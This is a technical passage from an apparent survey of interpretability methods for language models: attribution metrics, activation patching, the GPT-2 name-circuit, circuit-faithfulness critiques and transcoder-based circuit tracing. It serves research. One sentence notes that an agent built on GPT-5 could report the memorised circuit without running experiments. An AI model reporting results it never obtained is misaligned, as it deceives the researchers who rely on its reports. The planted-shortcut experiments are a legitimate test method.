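- Agreement with people: do the words that people marked come at the top of the ranking? The measure is average precision, which is 1 when all of them do.
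- Confidence indication: how accurately can a logistic regression predict the model's confidence from the gap between the word scores for the chosen label and those for the other labels?
- Faithfulness: how quickly does performance fall as the team masks the top-ranked words? The measure is the area under the performance curve, so lower is better.
- Rationale consistency: when two networks process the same text with similar internal activations, do they also get similar word scores?
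- Dataset consistency: when one network processes two texts with similar activations, do the texts get similar word scores?

The last two are rank correlations between differences in activations and differences in scores.

Gradient-based methods did best overall. After rescaling the measures and averaging them, the team found a gradient-based method in first or second place for all nine combinations of dataset and network, while LIME came first in two. The perturbation methods and LIME did better on confidence indication, as one would expect of scores computed from changes in the model's output. The faithfulness results for BERT are less flattering to the whole field than the overall ranking:

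| Area under the masking curve (lower is better) | e-SNLI | Movie reviews | Tweets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random scores | 56.1 | 49.3 | 56.5 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 38.0 | 49.1 | 39.3 |
| Input times gradient, L2 norm | 37.1 | 50.2 | 37.0 |
| Input times gradient, mean | 57.0 | 64.5 | 55.5 |
| LIME | 48.1 | 59.0 | 42.2 |
| Occlusion | 55.2 | 69.0 | 52.2 |
| Shapley values, sampled | 56.1 | 65.8 | 53.0 |

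On the short texts, the two L2 versions clearly beat random scores. On the long movie reviews no method did, and the results varied by about nine points between copies of the network. The way of reducing the gradient to one number mattered more than the choice between gradient methods. Input times gradient was the best method on e-SNLI with the L2 norm and worse than random with the mean. Atanasova and colleagues suspect that averaging so many entries smooths out the differences. (The published Shapley result for e-SNLI equals the random one down to the margin of error, which may be a copying slip.)

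The winning L2 versions give scores with no sign, so they don't show whether a word like "good" helped or hurt. None of the five properties penalises them for this.

A method's agreement with people was separate from its faithfulness, and sometimes had little to do with what the network had learned. On the movie reviews, the L2 gradient had an average precision of 0.108 for trained LSTMs and 0.106 for untrained ones. The methods also needed different amounts of computation. For BERT, sampling Shapley values took about 330 times as much computation as the gradient on e-SNLI, and about 4,500 times as much on the movie reviews.

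### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Most later tests of faithfulness use two measures from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human-marked rationales. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted label, and let r be the rationale, the words offered as the reason. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r),

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone).

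A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, because removing it greatly lowers the probability of the model's prediction, and low sufficiency, because keeping only the rationale lowers that probability little. In the example, the model gives "not good" a 0.82 probability of being negative. If the rationale is "not", removing it leaves "good" and lowers the probability to 0.12, so comprehensiveness is 0.70. Keeping only "not" lowers the probability to 0.62, so sufficiency is 0.20. For methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn as the rationale and average the results.

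LIME did best in their own experiments, with higher comprehensiveness than simple gradients on six of the seven datasets. On the fact-checking dataset FEVER, LIME scored 0.21, compared with 0.06 for gradients and 0.03 for random scores. On e-SNLI, it scored 0.44, compared with 0.18 for gradients, but Atanasova and colleagues found gradients with the L2 norm clearly more faithful than LIME on the same task. The two studies used different networks and measured different effects of deleting words (the change in the model's confidence in one, and in its performance in the other), so neither result refutes the other.

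### Texts the model never saw

Both measures, and most of the methods they evaluate, depend on running the model on text with words removed or masked. Removing words can leave an odd sentence such as "The film was not", and replacing half the words with a mask symbol makes the text even odder. If the model's confidence drops, it may have dropped because an important word is gone or because the input is unlike anything in the training data.

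Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this way of putting the problem is slightly off. For a given trained model, replacing the words clearly caused the drop; the problem is what determines the model's response to the replacement. They imagine a BERT classifier trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary. Masking explains each prediction by comparing it with the model's output for a lone mask symbol. The model didn't learn from the training data how to handle that symbol, so the output depends largely on the random starting weights and other settings. Readers expect the explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, but it partly reflects those weights and settings.

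The choice of replacement measurably affects the model's accuracy. Hase and colleagues tested five ways of removing random words from the inputs of BERT and the closely related RoBERTa. Hiding words from the attention mechanism or substituting the mask symbol reduced accuracy the least. Setting the word's embedding to zero, the baseline that *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* suggests for text, reduced it by up to 10.5 points more than the mask symbol did on movie-review sentences.

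They also compared the methods with random search, a deliberately crude method that tries random sets of words and keeps the one with the best sufficiency. Each method could run the model about 1,000 times. Random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. On the inference data, its average sufficiency was −1.5 percentage points, compared with 20 for LIME and 44 for integrated gradients. A negative value means that the model was more confident given the fragment than given the whole text. A low sufficiency score is therefore weak evidence that someone has found the model's reasons, since random search can find fragments that score better.

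Training the network on masked copies of its texts, so that masked input resembles its training data, greatly changed the measurements. On one question-answering dataset, the comprehensiveness that random search could reach fell from 56 to 32 points. But this training alters the model, so it doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing one.

### Disagreement in practice

The methods also disagree beyond toy examples. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a movie-review sentence in which the token "eastwood" gets the highest score of any token from the L2 gradient, the lowest from LIME and from input times gradient, and a middling one from integrated gradients. A developer who suspects that the classifier relies on actors' names couldn't tell from these scores whether it does.

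Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use such methods at work, and 21 of them had often found that the methods disagreed. The team then applied six methods to an LSTM that sorts news texts by topic and compared each method's eleven highest-scoring words, about a quarter of a typical text. For most pairs of methods, less than 10% of those words had the same rank in both lists. This measure is strict, since swapping two neighbouring words counts as two mismatches, but random lists would agree on only about 2%. When rank was ignored, the plain gradient and input times gradient shared 61% of their top words.

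The researchers showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they had no way to decide.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats agreement between explanation methods as a sign of quality and makes it a training objective for the model being explained. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, reject agreement as a standard. They found little agreement, especially for a transformer, and argue that no method has been shown to be reliable enough to judge the others against. The "not good" example supports them, because two scores can differ in sign and both be correct. Two methods can also agree because they share a flaw.

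### Shortcuts with a known answer

A better test uses a model whose predictions researchers can already explain. Bastings and colleagues made such models by planting shortcuts in three datasets. They invented new tokens, inserted them into copies of real texts and labeled each copy according to those tokens alone. In the simplest version, one token means "positive" and another means "negative". In a harder version, both tokens appear in the text and their order determines the label.

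Networks trained on the mixture scored at least 99.7% on test texts that all contained a shortcut. Networks trained on the original data scored 50% on the same texts, so nothing else in them could have revealed the label. A good attribution method should therefore rank the planted tokens highest. The table gives the share of planted tokens that each method ranked highest on short movie-review sentences.

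| Method | LSTM, one token | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, one token | BERT, ordered pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Input times gradient | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients, unknown-word (LSTM) or mask (BERT) baseline | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.77 |

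For BERT, the plain gradient is close to perfect, while input times gradient misses the planted token in seven cases out of ten. For the LSTM, input times gradient does better than the plain gradient on ordered pairs, where the plain gradient typically finds one of the two tokens and ranks the other low. The choice of baseline strongly affects integrated gradients on BERT. A method that finds an easy shortcut may also miss a harder one. In the LSTM, input times gradient finds all the single-token shortcuts, but only 35% of the tokens when the shortcut needs two tokens together in a long review.

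These results come from one training run per model, and a planted token that determines the label by itself is easier to find than most of what a network learns. Even when a method scores perfectly by highlighting both tokens of an ordered pair, the developer learns that the two tokens matter but not that their order does.

### What the impossibility theorems assume

Mathematical proofs can also guide the choice of method, but the choice still rests on assumptions. Lundberg and Lee show that only one solution in their class of additive scores has a certain set of desirable properties. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes similar support for integrated gradients. One axiom requires that two networks computing the same function get the same scores. Together with completeness and a few others, it singles out integrated gradients along a straight line. In 2025, Lundstrom and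 Razaviyayn added three more sets of axioms with the same result. The 2026 paper points out that each of these proofs fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) uses the axioms to argue against any method that is both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linear means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. The theorem concerns a user who sees only the scores and wants to know how the output would respond to a change in one feature, for example whether it would rise or fall.

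The core of the proof needs only one feature, with a value of 1 and a baseline of 0. Completeness forces the feature's score to equal f(1) − f(0), regardless of f's values in between. One model might follow f(t) = t. Another might rise from 0 to 1.2 at t = 0.8 and then fall, passing through 1 at t = 1. The feature scores +1 in both models, but raising it slightly increases the first model's output and lowers the second's. Linearity extends the construction to many features.

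The general theorem makes two assumptions. The baseline must include values away from the neighbourhood that the user asks about, as a baseline of zeros normally does. And the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with freely chosen bends elsewhere, as neural networks of reasonable size can. Then, for every way of deciding from the scores whether a model rises or falls,

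specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

where the two terms are the worst-case probabilities of recognising one behaviour and the other. A coin flip achieves 0.5 for each, so no decision rule can guarantee more than guessing.

This result concerns guarantees across all the models in the class, so the scores could still be useful for some networks produced by ordinary training. Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments because real training might impose helpful structure. On five tabular and three image datasets, SHAP and integrated gradients mostly stayed close to guessing. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular datasets, but no method did on the images. None of the experiments used text. The proof assumes features that vary continuously, but Bilodeau and colleagues say that it extends to features with more than a few distinct values. Words seem to qualify, since each could be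 replaced by any of thousands of others.

The scores are exactly right for a linear model. For a small enough change in a feature, the plain gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to it, because the gradient ignores the distant baseline. A user with a definite question can also test the model directly by changing the input many times and recording the output. For ten features and a model whose output changes no faster than its input, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of the cases in which a 5% change in a feature moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. For "not good", the direct method takes one extra run, with "good" deleted, to see whether the score goes up.

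Another option is to score groups of words rather than only single words. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that single-feature scores fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that group scores can succeed. In the example, scores of −0.5 for "not", +2 for "good" and −3 for the pair reproduce all four of the model's outputs, which no pair of single-word scores can do. But n words form 2ⁿ − 1 groups, so someone still has to choose which ones to score.

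### Attribution for generated answers

All of these experiments concern models that output a label or a number. A large language model writes its answer one token at a time, so there is no single score to divide among the words of the prompt. One natural substitute is the log-probability of the whole answer y given the prompt x:

log p(y | x) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

Any of the methods can use this sum, or only the terms that matter, as f(x). If a model answers a question about a bridge with "It opened in 1932", a user probably cares about "1932" and not about "It". Explaining a generated answer also involves a complication that a classifier doesn't have, because each token of the answer is an input to the tokens after it. Suppose the prompt led the model to write the name of the bridge, and the name then led it to the year. Deleting a sentence from the prompt while keeping the earlier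 part of the answer fixed misses this indirect influence. Letting the model write a new answer includes it, but the user then has to compare two texts that may differ in wording but not meaning.

Deleting one word at a time from a 2,000-word prompt takes 2,000 extra runs, and most of those words hardly matter by themselves. People who give a model several documents to answer from usually want to know which document it used. The 2025 *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* addresses this problem. Treating each document as one unit makes the calculation much easier, since exact Shapley values for three documents need only eight versions of the prompt. Removing a document also leaves a normal prompt, which is more like the text the model was trained on than a half-masked sentence is.

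The choice of method still matters. Suppose two of the three documents state the year, and either one is enough for the model to give it. Deleting just one of them changes nothing, so occlusion gives both a score of zero. That result is the one needed to check whether the answer would survive the withdrawal of one document. Someone checking which documents support the answer needs Shapley values, which split the credit equally between the two.

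## Changing a model's internals to find which parts do the work

Input attribution shows which words or documents affected an answer, but not which parts of the network carried their influence. Probes examine the network's internals, but the property a probe detects may have no effect on the output. To test whether the output depends on an internal part, researchers change that part while the model runs. Elazar and colleagues changed whole layers of BERT by deleting a property from its hidden states. Other researchers change much smaller parts, often single attention heads. Each layer of a transformer has several heads, which work in parallel, each with its own attention weights. These researchers aim to identify a circuit, a subset of components and connections that carries out a particular task.

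### Direct and indirect effects

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) borrows its approach from the statistics of cause and effect. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects their disease. The drug then affects the disease both directly and indirectly through aspirin, the mediator. In a language model, a change to the text corresponds to the drug, and any neuron or attention head can be the mediator.

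The team studied gender bias in GPT-2, a family of language models from 2019. In their worked example, the model continues "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1% of the time and "she" 22.4% of the time, a ratio of about 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raises the ratio to 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To measure the direct effect, the researchers run the "man" sentence but hold the mediator at its value for "nurse". To measure the indirect effect, they run the "nurse" sentence and set only the mediator to its value for "man". Researchers can run the same sentence through a model under any number of interventions, whereas they can't observe the same patient both taking a drug and not taking it.

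On sentences with a pronoun that could refer to either of two people, changing 10 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) had as large an effect as changing all of them. The heads acted mostly independently. Across models and datasets, the sum of their separate effects differed from their joint effect by at most 11.3%.

### Activation patching

Activation patching applies the same idea to any pair of prompts. For example, the clean prompt could be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end in "Mary", and in the altered prompt Mary could give the drink. The logit difference, m, is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

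1. Run the clean prompt, save every activation and record m.
2. Run the altered prompt and record m.
3. Run the altered prompt again, but replace one head's output with the one saved from the clean run.
4. Let the later layers recompute, and record m once more.

The share of the effect that this head recovers is

share = (m_patched − m_altered) / (m_clean − m_altered).

If m is +3.0 for the clean prompt, −3.0 for the altered one and −1.8 after patching, the head recovers (−1.8 + 3.0) / 6.0, or 20% of the effect. Researchers can replace a single head's output because each head adds its output to a running sum, the hidden state. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this additive structure critical for this kind of analysis.

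Researchers can also copy activations from the altered run into the clean one. Restoring clean activations ("denoising") tests whether a part is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while inserting altered ones ("noising") tests whether it is necessary. The results can differ. If either of two heads can produce "Mary" alone, restoring one recovers the behaviour fully, but corrupting one changes nothing. If the model needs both heads, restoring one recovers nothing, and corrupting one destroys the behaviour.

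What patching can find also depends on the altered prompt. The next word should be a name in both prompts above, so patching between them can't find the parts that make the model predict a name rather than another kind of word.

### How GPT-2 small finds the right name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) describe the best-known circuit in a language model in *Interpretability in the Wild*. It performs this task, which they call indirect object identification. On 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, GPT-2 small ranked the correct name above the other one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. A simple way to solve the task is to list the names, drop the one that occurs twice and output the other. The team attributes these steps to 26 attention heads in seven groups.

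| Heads | Number | Acting at | Role |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal its position |
| Previous-token | 2 | "went" | Copy information about "John" from the word before |
| Induction | 4 | second "John" | Attend to "went" and supply the same position signal |
| S-inhibition | 4 | final "to" | Use the signal to turn the name movers away from "John" |
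| Name mover | 3 | final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | final "to" | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | final "to" | Take over if the name movers fail |

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using path patching, a refinement of ordinary patching. In ordinary patching, a changed head affects every later head. Path patching isolates the route from one head, the sender, to a chosen receiver. It changes the sender while freezing all the other heads at their clean values, and records what would reach the receiver. A final run then changes only the receiver's input. The team first used the logits as the receiver and found the name movers. They then looked for the heads that determine where the name movers attend, and kept tracing back in this way to the repeated name.

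They also tested what each group does. The name movers, on average, put 0.59 of their attention on the correct name. The researchers then calculated what these heads would output if they attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The S-inhibition heads could pass on the name to avoid, its position, or both. To separate the two signals, the team replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from prompts in which one or both signals pointed to the wrong name. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.77 with the name signal reversed, to −0.99 with the position signal reversed, and to −3.16 with both reversed. In the last case, "John" scored higher than "Mary" by almost as much as "Mary" had originally scored higher than "John". A probe might have decoded both signals from the hidden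 states, but its accuracy could not have shown that position matters more to the output. Patching replaces everything a head outputs at once, so it could show this only with prompts that varied one signal at a time.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the 26-head circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside it, replacing each head's output with its average over prompts that had the same grammar but three different names instead of a repeated one. The average logit difference was about 3.10 with only the circuit's heads intact and 3.56 for the full model, giving a faithfulness of 87%. The test left the small non-linear networks between attention layers in place. The model can't do the task when all of these networks after the first layer are ablated, so the 26 heads are only part of the mechanism.

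A high score can also hide missing heads. When the team ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. They suspect that this redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of the network. A smaller circuit, without the backups and several other heads, was about as faithful as the full one. Wang and colleagues therefore added a completeness test. For every set K of heads in the circuit, the gap

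|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. The smaller circuit fails when K is the name movers, since it has nothing to replace them with and the model does. The full circuit passed for random sets and for whole groups of heads. But a search for the worst sets found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly the size of the original logit difference, so the circuit still leaves out something important.

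The minimality test checks whether each head is necessary by looking for a situation in which that head makes a difference. Every head had a situation in which it changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the original value, but 1% is a low threshold.

If the explanation is right that the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating the correct name as well should cause more errors. When the team inserted a short sentence about Mary just before John gives her something, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John instead lowered the error rate to 0.4%. The team concedes that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

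Backup heads also distort the scores of individual components, because ablating a main component activates its replacement. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) found that the backups scored 0.74 and the name movers 0.14 with ordinary patching. When they held randomly chosen later heads at their clean values, so that those heads couldn't compensate, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

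### What the score measures

The 87% figure depends on how Wang and colleagues ablated the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. They then rescored the name circuit using different procedures. Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads raised the median score well above 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the correct name more strongly than the full model did. This is a problem because the original paper describes the circuit in terms of connections. The score fell when they used activations from a single altered prompt instead of average activations, and when they ablated at every word position. Some combinations of these choices gave scores below 0%.

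The score also depends on whether we average the logit differences before computing a percentage or compute a percentage for each prompt and average those. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 1.5. Both average 2.25, so the circuit recovers 100%. Averaging the two percentages, 75% and 300%, gives 187.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first, which gives the lower score in their case too. Their average also hides that the circuit's logit difference is far above or below the model's on many individual prompts.

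Miller and colleagues argue that these choices partly define the task. They examined a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that reports the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only information about position, which is the same for every text. The connection therefore seems unnecessary when activations are swapped in from another text, which preserves that information, but essential when the activations are set to zero, which destroys it. An earlier study had counted the connection as part of the correct circuit, so three automatic search methods that missed it seemed to fail. Once the correct circuit was defined by swapping instead of zeroing, all three methods recovered it perfectly. In the name task, averages likewise preserve the information that a name comes next. The 87% therefore describes how GPT-2 small chooses between names, and a researcher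 who also wants to know how it determines that a name is due would have to use zeros.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

Even when the test procedure is fixed, more than one explanation may pass it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) checked this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. The main example has two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons, and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. The paper searched this network in two ways.

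Researchers looked for circuits first, running every possible subnetwork with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 reproduced the full network's outputs perfectly. For each of these circuits, they looked for ways to read the neurons as logic gates that stayed consistent from layer to layer. They found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or 45,543 explanations in all.

Starting from algorithms, they took two logical formulas for XOR and looked for neurons that could represent each intermediate step. One such formula is "A or B, but not both", whose intermediate steps are "A or B" and "A and B". They tested each assignment of neurons to steps with a form of patching, copying the relevant neurons' activations from a run on another input and checking that the output changed as the formula predicts. 159 assignments passed every check, including some for each formula.

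As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm search. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one assignment. The explanation counts are underestimates because the larger searches covered only the sparser circuits. Networks trained to compute several logical functions at once had fewer explanations, though the decline levelled off after four functions.

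The circuit search required only matching outputs, a weaker standard than Wang and colleagues used, and their completeness test would reject many of the 85 circuits. But the algorithm search did use interventions, and it still couldn't single out one explanation. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. Whether large language models have the same problem is unknown, because nobody can enumerate their circuits.

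Having several explanations is a problem for someone who wants to know which algorithm the model runs, though Méloux and colleagues point out that it may be acceptable to someone who only wants to predict or control the model. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't help much, because selecting by size still left more than one explanation in these experiments, and one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a different algorithm. Madsen and colleagues cite this work in their case against post-hoc tools.

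In large models, a circuit can also score well without representing a single mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports circuits in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, each limited to 5% of the model's size. The arithmetic circuit recovered 0.92 of the effect on arithmetic but only 0.04 on the name task. The name circuit recovered 1.06 on names and 0.15 on arithmetic. A search on an equal mixture of the two tasks returned one circuit that scored 0.92 and 0.84. A researcher who didn't know the prompts came from two tasks could have mistaken this circuit for a single mechanism.

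### How automatic methods score

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand, but most recent work automates the search. Exact patching needs a separate run for every connection. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients:

effect ≈ (a_altered − a_clean) · ∂m/∂a,

where a is the activation that passes along a connection. This is the straight-line estimate behind input times gradient, applied inside the network, and it is wrong wherever the slope changes. A variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several steps, as integrated gradients does.

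*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for such methods. Each method ranks the model's connections, and the benchmark measures the share of the effect recovered by circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the model. One of its scores, CMD, is the average distance between that share and 1, so 0 is best. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a later competition on the same benchmark. The last column below gives each method's AUROC for ranking a known circuit's connections above the others in a model trained to contain that circuit, so higher is better.

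| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Names, Llama-3.1 8B | Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 8B | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 8B | Known circuit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | – | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
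| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| EAP-IG, unstable connections removed | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.45 | – | – |

The methods do almost perfectly on the name task and worse on questions closer to ordinary use. Exact patching does poorly on Qwen, possibly because it requires so much computation that the team used fewer examples. It also scores each connection separately, so it can miss joint effects. The competition entry in the last row keeps only connections whose effect has a consistent sign across samples of the data. It matches or beats the other methods on the name task but does much worse on multiple-choice questions in Llama.

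Methods that score within a few hundredths of perfect on the names task in real models still rank many connections wrongly on the known circuit, where researchers can check the answer. High scores in the other columns therefore may not mean that a method has ranked the connections correctly. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that there is no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for a real transformer. Researchers instead write a small program, compile it into a transformer's weights and train a second transformer to carry out the same computation with more natural weights. Such models are useful for checking methods, but their circuits may be tidier than those that ordinary training produces.

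Vaidyanathan and colleagues also criticise the benchmark's scores. CMD gives a circuit with half the model's connections as much weight as one with 1%, although nearly any ranking recovers the behaviour at half size. The benchmark's other score rewards circuits for outperforming the full model. The researchers add two tests. The first measures how much performance the model loses when the circuit is ablated, and the second subtracts the damage this does to other tasks. Their search method, which scores sets of heads together, beat the gradient methods on both tests across five tasks and three models.

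Fast approximations of patching don't work everywhere. *Failure by Interference* (2025) reports that they did not produce reasonably faithful circuits for a task in which models must close parentheses correctly, so the researchers went back to full patching. Prompts are also hard to prepare, because each clean prompt needs an altered version that changes the right thing and little else. *CircuitKIT* (2026) identifies preparing these pairs as the practical bottleneck that has largely limited circuit discovery to a few standard tasks.

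The name task has become so standard that it is a poor test for AI agents that do interpretability research. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) shows that GPT-5 can reproduce the circuit from memory, including the numbers of individual heads. An agent built on such a model could report the right answer without running any experiments.

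## Splitting activations into features and tracing a prediction through them

Wang and colleagues traced the name task through attention heads but left the multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), the small non-linear networks between the attention layers, almost unexplained. MLPs consist of neurons, each of which computes one number from the hidden state. Interpreting neurons one by one is difficult because many of them respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The most famous example, which Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

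Anthropic's interpretability team therefore works with other units, called features. In March 2025 it published two companion papers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes a method for following features through a model on a single prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies that method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight production model.

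### More concepts than neurons

The usual explanation for unreadable neurons is superposition: a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it cannot give each concept a neuron of its own. In the notation of Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a hidden state x with n entries is a sum

x = Σⱼ aⱼfⱼ, for j = 1, …, m,

where each fⱼ is the direction of one feature, m is much larger than n, and almost all the strengths aⱼ are zero on any given text.

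For example, suppose a hidden state has two entries and must represent three features, with directions A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). When only A is present, the state is (1, 0). Its dot product is 1 with A and −0.5 with both B and C, so a network that ignores negative values correctly detects only A. When A and B are both present, the state is (0.5, 0.87) and its dot products with A, B and C are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The network still detects the right features, but at half strength. When all three are present, they cancel and the state is (0, 0).

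Packing features this tightly works only if they rarely occur together. It also prevents a reader from interpreting the entries individually, since the first entry changes whenever any of the three features appears.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to undo the packing. It turns a hidden state x into a long list of feature activations z and then rebuilds x from them:

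z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|.

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty. In the toy example, A + B + C = 0, so the state (1, 0) equals both A and 2A + B + C. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the activations sum to 1 in the first and 4 in the second, so the first has a lower penalty. A larger λ leaves fewer features active and makes the reconstruction worse. Some variants replace the penalty with a cap on the number of active features.

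The autoencoder learns features that nobody specified in advance. After training, researchers look at the texts on which a feature is most active and give the feature a label, such as "Texas".

A transcoder has the same form as an autoencoder, but it receives an MLP's input and learns to predict that MLP's output y, so the first term becomes ‖y − ŷ‖². It can therefore stand in for a step of the computation, whereas an autoencoder redescribes a state. At least one MLP lies between autoencoder features at two different layers, and how it passes on one feature's effect depends on everything else in the state, which complicates tracing. Replacing the MLP with a transcoder can make the route from one feature to the next linear.

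### From a prompt to a graph

Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the hidden state at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Their method has six steps.

1. Train the transcoder. At layer ℓ, the feature activations are a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ), where JumpReLU sets everything below a threshold to zero. The predicted MLP output adds up contributions from that layer and all earlier ones: ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} W_dec^{k→ℓ} a^k. Training minimises the squared error over all layers plus a sparsity penalty. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features.
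2. Substitute it for the MLPs. The attention layers stay as they are. The result is the replacement model.
3. Correct it for one prompt. At every layer and position, add an error term equal to whatever the transcoder got wrong, and freeze the attention weights and the scaling factors at the values they had in the original model.
4. Compute the edges. With these parts frozen, the direct effect of a source feature s on a target feature t is a_s · w_{s→t}, its activation times a fixed weight. The effects on t add up exactly to its input before thresholding. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 onto a "say Austin" feature, it contributes 2.
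5. Prune. Take the absolute values of the edges, scale them so that those entering each node sum to 1, and put them in a matrix A. The powers of A measure longer paths, so the total influence of one node on another is an entry of B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I. Nodes and edges with little influence on the output go. By default this removes about nine nodes in ten and costs about 20% of the behaviour explained.
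6. Intervene in the original model. Suppress or add features and check whether the output and the other features change as the graph predicts.

The drawing from step 5 is called an attribution graph. It may still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so the researchers group features with similar roles by hand.

After step 3, the corrected model's output exactly matches the original model's on that prompt. The error terms guarantee this match by adding whatever the features miss, so it is not evidence for the explanation. Error terms also have no inputs in the graph, so any path traced back to one stops there.

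### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". It might do this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

The graph contains both kinds of route. In one, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, the word "capital" activates features that promote saying a capital, and both sets of features activate features that promote "Austin". The other goes more directly from "Dallas" to "Austin".

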